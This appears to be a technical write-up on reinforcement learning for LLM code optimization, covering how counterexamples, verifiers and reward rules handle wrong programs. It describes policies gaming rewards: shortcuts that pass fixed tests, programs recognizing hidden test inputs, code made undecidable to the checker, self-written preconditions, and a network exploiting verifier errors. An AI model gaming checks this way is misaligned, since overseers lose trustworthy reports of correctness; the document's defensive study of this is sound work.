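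By the break-even rule, a wrong program that passes the tests 8.27% of the time has to be 12 times as fast as correct code to break even, and one that passes 2.11% of the time has to be 47 times as fast. Those rates are averages over the mistakes of human contestants, who were mostly trying to get the right answer. A policy trained for speed may settle on mistakes that few contestants made, such as using a narrower number format or omitting a check. If a fixed suite accepts such a mistake, the policy will keep earning reward for it.

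## How could counterexamples be added to the tests behind a training reward?

A training run can search for inputs on which the policy's candidate programs fail and add those inputs to the tests behind the reward. Programs that fail on a stored input then stop earning reward on that task. How much this helps depends on how many candidates the run verifies and on whether it returns to the same task.

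### One training step

Take the earlier task of adding up a list of numbers, where the wrong shortcut is to use 32-bit totals. With whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, one training step could work like this:

1. The policy writes five candidates.
2. The training system runs them on the task's stored tests, which all use short lists. Any candidate that fails a test scores zero.
3. The system sends the remaining candidates to a verifier, or runs each one alongside the target on many generated inputs and looks for a difference.
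4. The check finds a counterexample, a list of 214,749 numbers that are all 10,000. The system runs the target on this list and stores it with the target's output, 2,147,490,000.
5. The system runs the other candidates on the new test too. It gives zero to those that fail and pays the rest according to their speedup.
6. The training algorithm updates the policy.

Step 5 should come before any reward is assigned. If three of the five candidates use 32-bit totals, one counterexample is enough to reject all three, even if the verifier has examined only one of them.

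Step 3 can have several stages. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) describes a system that starts with syntax checks and a quick comparison of checksums, then calls an equivalence checker. If the checker cannot decide whether the code is equivalent, the system adds runtime checks.

Step 4 is easy in optimization because running the target program gives the correct output for any allowed input. When a model writes a program from a description in words, there may be no target program to run. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) addresses this harder case, in which a new problem comes with neither test inputs nor trusted outputs.

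The target will usually return something even for a list that breaks the task's rules, and a correct candidate may return something else. The system therefore needs a separate check that each input is allowed. For example, in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a short validator program for each problem.

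Some inputs also have several correct outputs. If the target finds one of two equally short routes through a map, a test that stores the target's route rejects a candidate that finds the other. Krawiec and colleagues use an SMT solver to check whether a counterexample has only one correct output. If it does, they store the input and output as an ordinary test. Otherwise they store the input alone and call the solver for every program they test on it, which is much slower.

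### Verifying every candidate that passes

One way to run the loop is to verify every passing candidate before rewarding it. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model this way on short pieces of LLVM code. The equivalence checker Alive2 examines every candidate, and its verdict is part of the reward. In the stage that trains for correctness, a candidate in the right format scores at least 2 if Alive2 proves it correct and less than 2 otherwise.

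In this design, stored counterexamples let the system reject some wrong candidates sooner and with less compute. They don't make the reward stricter, because a candidate that fails a stored test is wrong and a reliable verifier would have rejected it anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy writes 1,000 candidates. Of these, 700 pass the original tests, but 140 of those are wrong. Counterexamples stored earlier in training would reject 70 of the wrong ones. If the verifier checks every candidate that passes, adding these counterexamples to the tests reduces its calls from 700 to 630. With or without them, only the 560 correct candidates earn a reward.

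The saving is at most 20% here, because the verifier still has to prove all 560 correct candidates. It shrinks further as the policy improves and fewer of its passing candidates are wrong. STOKE saves more because most of its random edits produce wrong programs. A training run with a good policy might gain more from storing proofs, so that the verifier does not prove the same program twice.

### Verifying only some candidates

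A training run often cannot verify every candidate that passes the tests. Proofs may take too long, or no checker may be able to handle the code, as with SuperCoder's programs. The system can then verify a random share of the passing candidates and reward the rest based on the tests alone.

The same invented numbers give a different result if the system verifies one passing candidate in ten:

| Invented example, 1,000 candidates | Verifier calls | Candidates paid | Wrong candidates paid |
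|---|---|---|---|
| Verify all, original tests only | 700 | 560 | 0 |
| Verify all, with stored counterexamples | 630 | 560 | 0 |
| Verify one in ten, original tests only | 70 | 686 | 126 |
| Verify one in ten, with stored counterexamples | 63 | 623 | 63 |

With sampling, the stored counterexamples halve the number of wrong candidates that earn a reward. The verifier could not do this alone, because it examines only 63 or 70 candidates. It helps mainly by supplying inputs that the system can then use to test every candidate.

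Storing the input matters because sampling alone is a weak deterrent. If the system verifies 10% of candidates, a shortcut that passes every test still gets its reward 90% of the time. By the break-even rule from the previous section, the shortcut has a higher expected reward than correct code whenever it is more than 1.11 times as fast. Once the system has stored an input that exposes the shortcut on a task, the shortcut always fails on that task. The system still has to find that input first, which takes ten appearances of the shortcut on average.

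A search that compares the candidate with the target on generated inputs behaves similarly. If the search finds a particular fault in one run out of five, storing the input that exposed it raises the chance of catching that fault on the same task from 20% to 100%.

The system could also verify candidates in the background while training continues. If a proof takes ten minutes and an update takes one, the policy goes through about ten updates before the system finds that it rewarded an incorrect candidate. Adding the counterexample to the tests prevents later rewards for the same mistake but does not reverse those updates.

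Another option is to give refuted candidates a negative reward instead of zero. Suppose honest code earns 1.4 and a shortcut earns 3 unless it is refuted. If 10% of candidates are verified, the shortcut averages 2.7 before any penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed 13 for honest code to score higher on average. A penalty that large would also punish honest mistakes, and the policy could avoid it by copying the target, which earns 1 at no risk.

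### Why training gets less from each test than STOKE does

STOKE devotes a whole search to one target and can run millions of candidates on each new test. SuperCoder's training run visited each of its 7,872 tasks once. In the version that Wei and colleagues trained on groups of candidates, the policy wrote five candidates per task. If one of the five had produced a counterexample, the system could have used it to test only the other four.

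Stored inputs would be more useful if a run visited fewer tasks more often. With the same number of candidates, a run could visit 787 tasks ten times each, and a counterexample found on the first visit could be reused in the next nine. Chambon and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on 1,000 problems, or at least ten visits per problem on average. But repeated visits give the policy more chances to learn answers that work only for those tasks, and it may generalize less well from a smaller set of tasks.

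A second difference is that a language model keeps no list of excluded programs. The policy can write a refuted program again on its next attempt at the problem, so the guarantee that a CEGIS search eventually stops does not apply. The stored test prevents that program from earning a reward, but only the training updates make the policy less likely to write it.

Those updates can fail to do so. Suppose all five candidates use 32-bit totals and the new test rejects all of them. Each scores 0, which is also the group's average, so a training algorithm that compares candidates within a group learns nothing from the task. When Fang and colleagues applied such an algorithm directly to their small model, training often collapsed because most candidates failed verification. Their reward therefore also gives credit to candidates whose text resembles the compiler's own optimized code, even if they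 are wrong.

A mistake can also spread between tasks in training because a policy uses the same parameters for every task, whereas STOKE's search for one function has no effect on its search for the next. Rewarding a shortcut on one task can make the policy more likely to use it on all tasks, and refuting it on one task can have the opposite effect.

The counterexamples may then arrive too slowly. At SuperCoder's group size, each update covers 16 tasks and 80 candidates. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tenth of the candidates use a new shortcut that passes the stored tests, and that the system verifies a tenth of all candidates. On average, an update would reward the shortcut about seven times and refute it less than once. Over SuperCoder's 492 updates, the system would find about 394 counterexamples, covering at most 5% of the tasks, and by then the run would have finished with those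 tasks.

### What happens when the reward changes

Adding a test changes more than the reward of the candidate that fails it. The signum example from the first section had four candidates with an average reward of 1.25. Adding zero to the tests has the following effect on the group:

| Candidate | Reward before | Compared with average | Reward after | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
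| Crashes | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Copies the target | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Correct, four instructions | 1.5 | +0.25 | 1.5 | +0.875 |
| Two-step, wrong at zero | 2.5 | +1.25 | 0 | −0.625 |

The new test makes training favor the correct fast version much more strongly. It also means that copying the target, which used to earn a below-average reward, now earns an above-average one. If many tests are added at once and most optimization attempts start to fail, the policy may learn that copying is safest.

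The group's average reward halves, although the policy has not changed. A falling reward curve may therefore mean that the policy is getting worse or that the tests are getting better. Rewards are also hard to compare when the tests come from different sources. *ATGen* (2025), which trains a test generator adversarially, reports that a code model earned a higher reward with that generator's tests than with tests from an ordinary language model. Because the tests differ, the higher reward alone does not show that the model wrote correct programs more often.

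Some training algorithms, including the one used in SuperCoder's main run, train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the policy's reward, and then compare the actual reward with the prediction. Suppose the policy had learned to produce the two-step candidate, so the critic predicted a reward of 2.5. After the new test is added, the correct version's reward of 1.5 is still below that prediction, so training discourages the correct version until the critic adjusts. Comparing candidates within a group avoids this problem, as long as the system scores the whole group on the same version of the tests.

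The new tests can also distort the speed measurement. Wei and colleagues measured each program's speedup on the same tests they used for correctness. If nine tests take a millisecond each and the list of 214,749 numbers takes 50 milliseconds, that list accounts for 85% of the running time, and the reward mostly measures speed on very long lists. If a run used separate timing tests, as Chambon and colleagues did, it could add counterexamples to the correctness tests without changing how it measures speed.

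If a reward gives partial credit, adding similar counterexamples can give one mistake extra weight. Krawiec and colleagues' genetic programming system, for example, scores a program by the number of stored tests it passes, so ten counterexamples that expose the same mistake count ten times as much as one. Zhang and colleagues limit this effect by grouping tests according to which wrong programs they reject and choosing some from each group.

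Krawiec and colleagues also found that a single hard counterexample can stall the loop. If the system verifies only programs that pass every stored test, and no program passes the hard one, it finds no new counterexamples. Their later version also verifies programs that pass a chosen share of the tests. A training run could do the same with candidates that have already scored zero. This would produce more test inputs, but it would use verifier time on programs known to be wrong.

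A simple way to limit these effects is to change the tests in stages. The system collects counterexamples in the background, keeps the suite fixed for, say, 100 updates, and then adds them all at once. Rewards within a stage are comparable, and a drop in reward at the start of a stage shows how much the new tests reject. The drawback is that a shortcut can keep earning reward until the stage ends, even after the system has found a counterexample to it.

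### Making one counterexample cover many tasks

A stored list of 214,749 numbers is useful on one task, but the rule behind it, "the longest allowed list, filled with the largest allowed value", applies to every task that takes a list of numbers. A system that saves this rule as a small input generator can test thousands of tasks for overflow after a single counterexample, including tasks the run has not reached yet. The target gives the correct output for each task.

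Rules for generating test inputs have to fit each task's limits. The longest allowed list may be 100 numbers on one task and a million on another, so the generator must read the limits from the task or rely on a validator. Large inputs also take longer to run, and the system runs them on every candidate program. Some counterexamples don't generalize to other tasks, such as an input that exposes one program's special case for x = 3.

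Chambon and colleagues had a language model write ten input generators per problem, which shows that a model can produce such programs in large numbers. It wrote them from the problem descriptions before training began, whereas generators based on counterexamples would target the mistakes the policy is currently making.

### Re-scoring old candidates

After adding a new test, the system can run it on the candidates saved for that task and correct their scores. This matters if the system uses old candidates for further training. For example, Wei and colleagues also tried training a model on the best of eight candidates for each task. Any false passes among the selected candidates would become examples to imitate, unless a later test ruled them out.

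Saved programs can also be used to check new tests. If programs that a verifier has proved correct fail on a new input, then the input breaks the task's rules, the verifier was wrong or the programs give varying outputs. Chambon and colleagues use saved human solutions to compare reward designs. Their offline simulator replays the solutions under each design and measures whether the reward rises steadily with the quality of the solution. When they later trained a 7-billion-parameter model, designs that did well on this measure tended to produce better results, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

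Re-scoring takes more work for speed than for correctness, because a timing from last week may not be comparable with one from today. When Chambon and colleagues timed stored programs again, the rank correlation between old and new timings was only 0.54. It rose to 0.96 after they corrected for gradual changes in the timing service. Re-scoring also does not undo the updates the policy received from the old scores. The only sure way to undo them is to retrain from an earlier copy of the model.

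### Keeping the tests hidden

A policy that sees the test inputs can write a program that recognizes them and returns stored answers. Ye, Ghai and colleagues therefore call it unsafe to reveal inputs when tests decide whether a program is acceptable (*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, 2026). When a program must instead come with a proof that covers all inputs, revealing some of them can affect which inputs run fast, but not whether the program is correct.

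Hiding the tests also withholds counterexamples that could help a policy correct its program. A policy that learned its sum was wrong on a list of 214,749 numbers could probably fix the program, but a score of zero doesn't show where the error is. Fang and colleagues put the checker's error messages into later training prompts, which is reasonable because Alive2 also checks the corrected program.

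Where there is no proof, the system can reveal one counterexample and score the corrected program on others from the same generator. Ye and colleagues used a similar precaution in AQUEDUCT, where language-model agents translate existing programs into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The agents build up a shared set of tests, but those that repair a translation do not see all of the evidence against it, so every repair has to pass some tests that the repairing agent has not seen.

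Even when tests are hidden, a policy can infer things about them from the reward. Over many attempts at a task, it can learn, for example, that short lists always pass and that one long list does not. A slowly growing suite gives it time to learn such patterns, so fresh inputs from a generator are safer than a few fixed ones.

### Measuring what still gets through

The stored tests cannot be used to measure how many incorrect candidates still pass them. To measure that rate, the system has to set aside some verifier time to check a random sample of rewarded candidates, and keep the resulting counterexamples out of the tests.

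To find as many wrong programs as possible, the system should verify the fastest candidates, since shortcuts tend to be fast. But the share of wrong programs is probably higher among these candidates than overall, so estimating the overall share requires a separate random sample.

Estimating the share of rewarded candidates that are wrong can take hundreds of checks. If the share is about 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 460 checks. If 300 random checks find no wrong candidate, the true share is probably below 1%. These figures assume that the checks find every mistake, and checks that miss some will make the estimate too low.

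AQUEDUCT's results show why the separate measurement matters. Ye and colleagues repaired each translation until it matched the original program on every test in the set or the budget ran out. They then ran the translations once on tests that no agent had seen. Across 40 programs, the translations passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. Some of the failures may come from translations that ran out of budget, but the agents' own tests did not catch the rest.

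### Paying only for proofs

A stricter alternative is to reward a candidate only when it comes with a proof. Ye and colleagues ask an agent for a faster function and a proof that it equals the original on every input, and Lean checks the proof. Agents found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 small functions. Ye and colleagues did not use this check as a training reward, though they suggest training on records of such attempts.

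The proof requirement still allows programs that are fast only on common inputs. In the list example, a candidate can use 32-bit totals when the list has at most 214,748 numbers and run the original code otherwise. The agent then only has to prove that the fast part is correct on short lists. The program has to check the list's length, but it keeps most of the shortcut's speed.

The main drawback is that correct programs without a proof get no reward. Ye and colleagues point out that a failed proof does not show whether the program is wrong or the proof is incomplete. A policy trained with this reward would probably learn to favor changes that are easy to prove correct, such as removing a repeated calculation, over larger changes that might make the program much faster.

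The method also needs code that Lean can reason about. Ye and colleagues excluded functions that read files or use the network, and they had to translate their larger programs into Lean first. After optimization, the translated programs ran at about 15% of the speed of the originals on average. The proofs relate the optimized version only to the translation, so they would not catch a mistake in the translation itself.

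### Building a larger suite before training

The other option is to find the difficult inputs first and then keep the tests fixed. Zhang and colleagues have a language model write wrong programs for each problem and keep those that pass some but not all of the original tests. They show these programs to a model and ask for inputs that make them fail. A reference solution gives the correct outputs, and a new test stays in the suite only if it rejects at least one of the wrong programs. This gives about 200 tests per problem, twice the original number.

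A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these tests with a reward for correctness alone solved 68.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% for a model trained on the original tests. Part of the gain came from giving a little credit for passing some of the tests. Without that credit, the model trained on the new tests solved 67.8%.

A fixed suite avoids most of the problems of a changing reward. Scores remain comparable, people can inspect the tests before they affect the policy, and each task's difficult inputs are in place the first time the policy trains on it. The last advantage is large for a run like SuperCoder's, which never repeats a task.

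But the suite reflects only the mistakes of the programs used to build it. Zhang and colleagues' filter discards any wrong program that passes all of the original tests, though the new tests may still catch some of these. The collected programs also came from a model that had no reason to write fast code, so few of them would contain shortcuts such as 32-bit totals.

A run could start with a suite like this and add counterexamples during training. The larger suite would cover each task's first visit, and the verifier could search mainly for mistakes that appear only after the policy starts earning speed rewards.

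## What happens when the verifier is wrong or gives no answer?

So far, the verifier has either proved a candidate correct or returned a real counterexample. Actual checkers also report counterexamples on which the candidate is right, accept wrong programs and run out of time. A training system that takes these verdicts at face value can punish correct programs or pay for wrong ones:

| Verdict | Effect on the test suite | Effect on the reward |
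|---|---|---|
| Counterexample on which the programs agree | Gains a test that the candidate passes | A correct program earns nothing |
| Counterexample outside the specification | Gains a test that correct programs can fail | Correct programs earn nothing on this task from then on |
| Proof of a wrong candidate | No change | A wrong program earns its full speedup |
| No answer | No change | Depends on the rule for undecided candidates |

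### Counterexamples on which the programs agree

STOKE's solver did not finish when it had to model two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions exactly, and some of the programs that Schkufza and colleagues tested contain four. STOKE therefore treats each of these operations as an *uninterpreted function*, which means the solver can assign it any outputs as long as the same inputs always give the same output.

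Proofs remain valid under this simplification, because two programs that agree whatever the unknown function does also agree when it is real multiplication. Counterexamples are less reliable. Suppose the target computes x × 2 with a 64-bit multiplication and the candidate computes x + x. The solver can pick x = 3 and let the unknown function return 7 for the inputs 3 and 2. The target then returns 7 and the candidate returns 6, so the solver reports x = 3. This is a *spurious counterexample*, an input that a verifier reports although the candidate is right on it.

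Running both programs on x = 3 exposes the mistake, because both return 6. The pair "x = 3, output 6" is a valid test, but it does not exclude x + x. The basic loop's guarantee that every failure removes at least one candidate therefore no longer holds. The search can propose x + x again, the solver can return x = 4, and this could continue through all 2^64 inputs.

STOKE's random edits would eventually move the search away from x + x, but that program would keep a correctness term of 1 and could never be the final result. Each return to it would also trigger another slow proof attempt. Some proofs about multiplication still succeed despite the simplification. Schkufza and colleagues report that the checker verified STOKE's Montgomery code against the unoptimized original.

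When a counterexample is spurious, banning the candidate, as Souper did with failed circuits in 2017, lets the search continue but discards a correct program. Telling the solver that 3 × 2 = 6 corrects it for only one input out of 2^64. A general rule, such as x × 2 = x + x, covers every input, but somebody has to supply it. The synthesizer can also run the slow, exact check only on candidates whose counterexamples turn out to be spurious.

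A training system should run the original program and the candidate on every counterexample the checker reports before it changes a reward. If the outputs match, the checker has not refuted the candidate, and the system should treat the verdict as "no answer". Without this check, a candidate that replaces a multiplication with a faster addition, a common way to speed up code, could receive zero reward every time.

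This comparison can mislead for LLVM's intermediate code, where an addition can carry a flag indicating that signed overflow never happens. Suppose the target adds 1 to an 8-bit number without the flag, and the candidate does the same addition with the flag. At 127, an ordinary processor returns −128 for both, but the candidate's result is undefined, and a later compiler pass may rely on the flag and change what the program does. So 127 is a real counterexample even though the two runs agree. An interpreter that tracks undefined values would show the difference.

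### Inputs outside the specification

In C, a compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with the constant 1 when x is a signed 32-bit number. The two differ only at 2,147,483,647, where the sum overflows and the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined. On most processors the sum wraps round to a negative number, so the unoptimized code returns 0. If a system stores that input with the output 0 as a test, the test will keep rejecting programs that are correct by C's rules, including the constant 1. A spurious counterexample with a correct stored output would only waste time.

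The equivalence checker Alive2 avoids the problem by checking *refinement* instead of plain equality. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new code must return the same result on every input for which the original is defined, and must not add undefined behaviour. On inputs for which the original is undefined, the new code may do anything.

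Many restrictions come from the surrounding program instead of the language. Liao and colleagues give an example with an 8-bit value V, where the target tests whether 0 − V is negative and the candidate tests whether V is nonzero. At V = −5, the target returns false because 0 − V is 5, while the candidate returns true. But in the original program V was x AND 127, which is never negative. A checker given only the fragment would return −5 or another negative number as a counterexample.

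A *precondition* supplies the missing fact, here that V lies between 0 and 127. The checker adds it to the formula, so the solver cannot return an input that violates it. In Alive2, a precondition is an assumption in the code. Violating it is undefined behaviour, so the refinement check accepts any behaviour on those inputs.

A precondition that is too narrow causes the opposite error, a valid proof that doesn't cover every input the program will receive. The system should take preconditions from the surrounding code or the task's rules, because a policy that could write them could exclude exactly the inputs on which its program fails.

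Preconditions can also change after a suite has grown. If a new precondition allows more inputs, every stored test stays valid. If it allows fewer, the system has to recheck the stored inputs and drop those the new precondition forbids. Liao and colleagues describe how to tell these cases apart by using Alive2 to compare the same code under the old and new preconditions in both directions. If the new precondition is strictly weaker, Alive2 accepts the change in only one direction.

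For C programs, a system can also look for undefined behaviour directly with LLVM's undefined behaviour sanitizer, which adds checks that report it as the program runs. According to Sasnauskas and colleagues, the sanitizer detects every kind of undefined behaviour that Souper exploits. Running the target under the sanitizer on each new counterexample would catch the overflow in `x + 1 > x` before the input was added to the suite.

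### Proofs of wrong programs

Sasnauskas and colleagues observed programs that misbehaved after Souper optimized them, and traced the failures to three causes besides bugs in Souper.

The first was LLVM, where some passes turned a well-defined program into an undefined one in ways that the rest of the compiler never exploited. For example, a pass might wrongly mark an addition as never overflowing. The compiler emits an ordinary addition anyway, and the program works. But Souper uses the mark to prove that a later comparison is always true, and replaces the comparison with a constant. These bugs were long known but hard to fix, because ordinary testing rarely showed their effects and LLVM's developers had not agreed on how to repair them.

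In the second case, the application was at fault. Some programs rely on undefined behaviour that LLVM happens to compile harmlessly. For example, a programmer might use `x + 1 > x` to detect overflow, and Souper could remove the check. Only the third case involved a solver error, an incorrect result from Z3, the SMT solver that Souper used. Z3's developers fixed the bug quickly after it was reported.

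In the first two cases the proof was correct for the specification Souper used, but that specification differed from what the program needed. Users can reduce the risk by turning off some LLVM passes or telling Souper not to exploit undefined behaviour.

Sasnauskas and colleagues checked Souper in several ways. They used it to compile random programs generated by Csmith and large programs with good test suites, including LLVM itself and the SPEC CINT 2006 benchmarks. Several SPEC programs misbehaved until the researchers stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behaviour. Some of LLVM's own tests failed even then, probably because LLVM used uninitialized memory. The researchers also read hundreds of optimizations by hand, posted results for LLVM developers to inspect, and compared Souper's results with those of Alive, a tool with a separate description of LLVM's instructions. They still warned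 that Souper might contain bugs.

The checks catch different kinds of errors. A second solver can catch a bug like the one in Z3, and it is easy to add because Souper writes its queries in a format that most solvers accept. But a second solver given the same formula will not catch a mistake in the formula itself. A separate description of the instructions, such as Alive's, can catch such a mistake. Alive would still accept the removal of an overflow check, since it also treats overflow as undefined where the code says so. Running the optimized program's own tests exposed failures of this kind, so tests remain useful even after a proof.

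To keep proofs fast, STOKE's checker also assumes that code accesses the stack, the memory area for a function's local data, only at fixed distances from the stack pointer. If a candidate reached the same data through a computed address, the checker could treat one location as two and miss an interaction between the accesses.

In training, a wrong proof has the same effect as a false pass. Shypula and colleagues' network, described in the first section, learned to produce incorrect programs that its verifiers accepted because of errors in their description of the processor. A training run should therefore also execute a sample of its proved candidates on freshly generated inputs.

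### Proofs up to a bound

Alive2 checks a loop by unrolling it, which means copying the loop's body a fixed number of times. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) points out that this leaves later iterations unchecked. For the list-summing task, suppose the checker unrolls the loop eight times. With numbers up to 10,000, the total never exceeds 80,000, so a candidate with 32-bit totals passes, even though its total can overflow once the list reaches 214,749 numbers.

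If a checker covers only the first eight iterations of a loop, a pass means "no counterexample within eight iterations", and a system should record it that way. The check can still be useful, because many mistakes show up in the first few iterations. But a policy that trains against a fixed bound earns full reward for programs that fail just beyond it, much as it does with a fixed test suite that contains only short lists. Testing on long generated inputs would catch some of these failures.

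Using numbers with fewer bits is another way to get an answer. When Alive2 times out, Liao and colleagues halve all the integer widths, lower the precision of floating-point numbers in the same way, and try again. If the check still times out when no further reduction is possible, they count the attempt as a failure. A proof at a smaller width may not hold at a larger one. For example, if the target returns x, a candidate that returns x AND 255 is correct for every 8-bit x, but at 16 bits it is wrong for x = 256.

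### Rewarding undecided candidates

If the verifier gives no answer, a compiler only misses an optimization. Souper kills its solver when the time limit expires and keeps the original code. It also skips any piece of code larger than 1 kilobyte in its internal format, because large queries could take exponentially long. Fang and colleagues note that a system can always return the original code after a timeout.

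A training system also has to decide how to reward an undecided candidate. It can give the same reward as for a correct candidate, give zero, or *mask* the candidate, which means leaving it out of the update. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares the candidates in a group by subtracting the group's mean reward from each candidate's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Kim and Yun, 2026, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*). A positive result makes the candidate more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

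In a hypothetical group of four candidates, the first copies the target and earns 1. The second makes a small change that is proved correct and earns 1.2. The checker refutes the third, which earns 0. The fourth restructures a loop and runs 2.2 times as fast, but the checker times out on it.

| Rule for the loop rewrite | Copy | Small rewrite | Refuted program | Loop rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
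| Pay its speedup, 2.2 | −0.13 | +0.13 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| Pay nothing | +0.81 | +1.17 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Mask it | +0.51 | +0.89 | −1.40 | no update |
| Pay 1, as for a copy | +0.43 | +0.85 | −1.71 | +0.43 |

Rewarding the undecided program for its full speedup makes it by far the most attractive in the group, whether or not it is correct. It also rewards any change that stops the checker from giving an answer. For example, a wrong shortcut could add a × (b + 1) − a × b − a to its result. This expression is always zero, even when the products overflow, so the output stays the same. It takes a few extra instructions, but its two 64-bit multiplications might be enough to keep a solver like STOKE's from giving an answer. If such variants turn up by chance, they receive more reward than the same shortcut in a form that the checker can refute, so training makes them more common even if the policy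 has no information about solvers.

Giving undecided programs no reward removes that incentive, but it treats a correct program the checker can't decide the same as a wrong one. A correct rewrite with speedup s gets more reward on average than an exact copy of the original only if the checker proves it on more than 1/s of attempts. A loop rewrite that triples the speed needs a proof more than a third of the time. A small local change that gives a 5% speedup needs one about 95% of the time, which is easy to achieve. The policy therefore moves towards short, local edits and away from loops and large rewrites. On SuperCoder's programs, which no existing checker could handle, exact copies would be almost the only candidates to get any reward.

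Fang and colleagues chose a rule of this kind deliberately. In their correctness stage, a candidate scores 2 or more only if it is proved correct, and it gets another point if it also matches the compiler's optimized code exactly. They say the aim is to generate easily verifiable transformations, which suits their task of short, local optimizations. An unchanged copy of the input would also pass the checker, so they use similarity to the compiler's output, and later the reduction in running time, to favour real optimizations over copies.

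Masking neither rewards nor penalizes the loop rewrite directly. But training still discourages wrong programs that the checker can refute, and not those it can't decide, so the remaining errors would tend to concentrate in the kinds of code the checker handles worst. Masking also discards training data. If the checker decides 40% of candidates, independently of one another, about a third of groups of five will have at most one decided candidate. A single candidate's reward always equals its group's average, so those groups contribute nothing to the policy update.

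The last rule in the table gives a timeout a reward of 1, because the system would then deliver the original code at its original speed. The policy therefore gains nothing over copying the target by making a shortcut undecidable, and it loses little when a large rewrite can't be proved. However, it cannot learn which of its undecided rewrites were good. It also keeps some incentive to avoid a verdict, because a wrong rewrite gets 1 if it is undecided and 0 if it is refuted.

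Before applying any of these rules, the system can try to reduce the number of undecided cases. It can run the candidate on many generated inputs, since one real difference in output shows that the candidate is wrong, or it can give the solver more time. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per check when they trained models to write mathematical proofs. A shorter limit would save computing time but leave more correct candidates undecided, and it would probably push the policy towards programs that are quick to prove correct.

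A time limit in seconds can also make the reward inconsistent, since the same program may get a proof on an idle machine and none on a busy one. Saving the verdict, as Souper does, keeps later rewards consistent. The system should save a timeout as undecided, so that a later check with more time can replace it.

### How often do checkers fail on model-written code?

Recent papers give only partial figures. Ye and colleagues report that Alive2 accepted 38.2% of the test programs from LLM-Vectorizer, which uses a language model to rewrite loops to process several values at once. That rate does not distinguish programs that were wrong from programs Alive2 could not decide. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* reports that Alive2 validated 20 of 30 loop-free LLVM transformations on fixed-width numbers, so loops are not the only difficulty. *Compiler-Runtime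 Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* says that compilers cannot make full use of language models' optimizations because such checkers have limited and unreliable coverage.

Benchmarks can hide the problem by leaving out cases the verifier can't decide. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) excludes code changes for which Alive2 gave no conclusive answer on more than 10% of the test cases. This exclusion makes its scores more trustworthy, but the scores cover only the kinds of code that Alive2 can mostly decide.

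A timeout is also poor evidence that a candidate is wrong or complicated. *Quokka* (2025) studies language models that write loop invariants. Its manual review of 50 timeouts found that the solver sometimes ran out of time on correct, trivial invariants, one of which stated only that two variables were equal. A rule that gives no reward after a timeout would have penalized those answers.

There is some evidence that systems with a verifier make fewer changes. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) trained a model to rewrite code so that a function's arguments are computed only when the function needs them. The model learned from the output of Wyvern, a hand-written optimizer, and Alive2 checked each rewrite when the model was in use. On about 76% of the benchmarks, the system transformed less code than Wyvern and produced slower programs, while on about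 10% its programs were as fast or faster. But Alive2 played no part in training, so the result does not measure the effect of a reward. Wyvern had also left about three quarters of the training functions unchanged, which may have taught the model to make few changes.

A direct test would be to train or run the same model with and without a proof requirement and compare the changes it attempts. Ye and colleagues list this experiment among the open questions.

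### Outputs that vary between correct programs

Some correct programs do not return exactly the same output as the target. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so a faster program that adds numbers in a different order would fail a test that requires an exact match. Ye and colleagues suggest replacing equality with a looser relation, such as a limit on the relative error, but warn that a loose relation lets a rewrite drop behaviour that callers need. A speed reward would favour programs that use up the whole tolerance, for instance by switching to less precise numbers. If outputs are random, the system can fix the random seed, or run the target several times on the same input and reject that input as an exact test if the results differ. For multithreaded programs, a useful counterexample has to record the schedule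 along with the input, and a proof has to compare the sequences of events that callers can observe.

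## What have experiments with growing test suites and verifier feedback shown?

Coding models have become slightly more accurate when the inputs on which earlier programs failed were added to the training tests than when the tests were fixed. Showing a model the inputs on which its last attempt failed has helped much more, at least on one small task with an exact checker. Almost all of these experiments reward correct code and ignore its speed, so they don't create the incentive to cheat that a speed reward does.

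### One model writes code and another tries to break it

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two language models side by side. The coder writes Python functions from descriptions. The tester reads the description and one of the coder's programs, then writes tests meant to make that program fail. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the tester gets a higher reward when they fail. The tester does the job of the verifier in CEGIS, but it can only search for counterexamples, not prove a program correct.

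Every training problem comes with a reference solution, which serves the same purpose as the target in optimization. A test consists of an input and the tester's expected output. The system runs the reference solution on the input and corrects the expected output if it is wrong. It discards tests that crash the reference solution or repeat an earlier test. The correction matters because testers are bad at predicting outputs. Even after training, the largest tester scored only about 37% on test validity on a separate benchmark.

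For each problem, the coder writes eight programs, and the tester writes eight suites of five tests against each program, so one visit to a problem can produce 320 new tests. The system runs each program on the 40 tests written against it and on tests stored from earlier visits, but not on the tests written against the other seven programs. If three programs shared a mistake and the tester exposed it in only one of them, the other two would not be penalized until the run returned to that problem.

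In one published example, a test aimed at a particular program exposed a bug that earlier tests had missed. The task is to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The coder's program fixes one number and moves two markers inwards through the sorted remainder, but after a match it does not skip repeated numbers. It passes the problem's eight original tests and the tests that the tester wrote before training, including a list of four zeros, where the markers meet before they can find a second match. After training, the tester wrote the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, for which the program reports −2, 1, 1 twice.

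Wang and colleagues use separate models to write programs and tests because a single model with access to its own program could write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them. Earlier systems with one model avoid this by hiding the program during test writing, so the tests have to be general.

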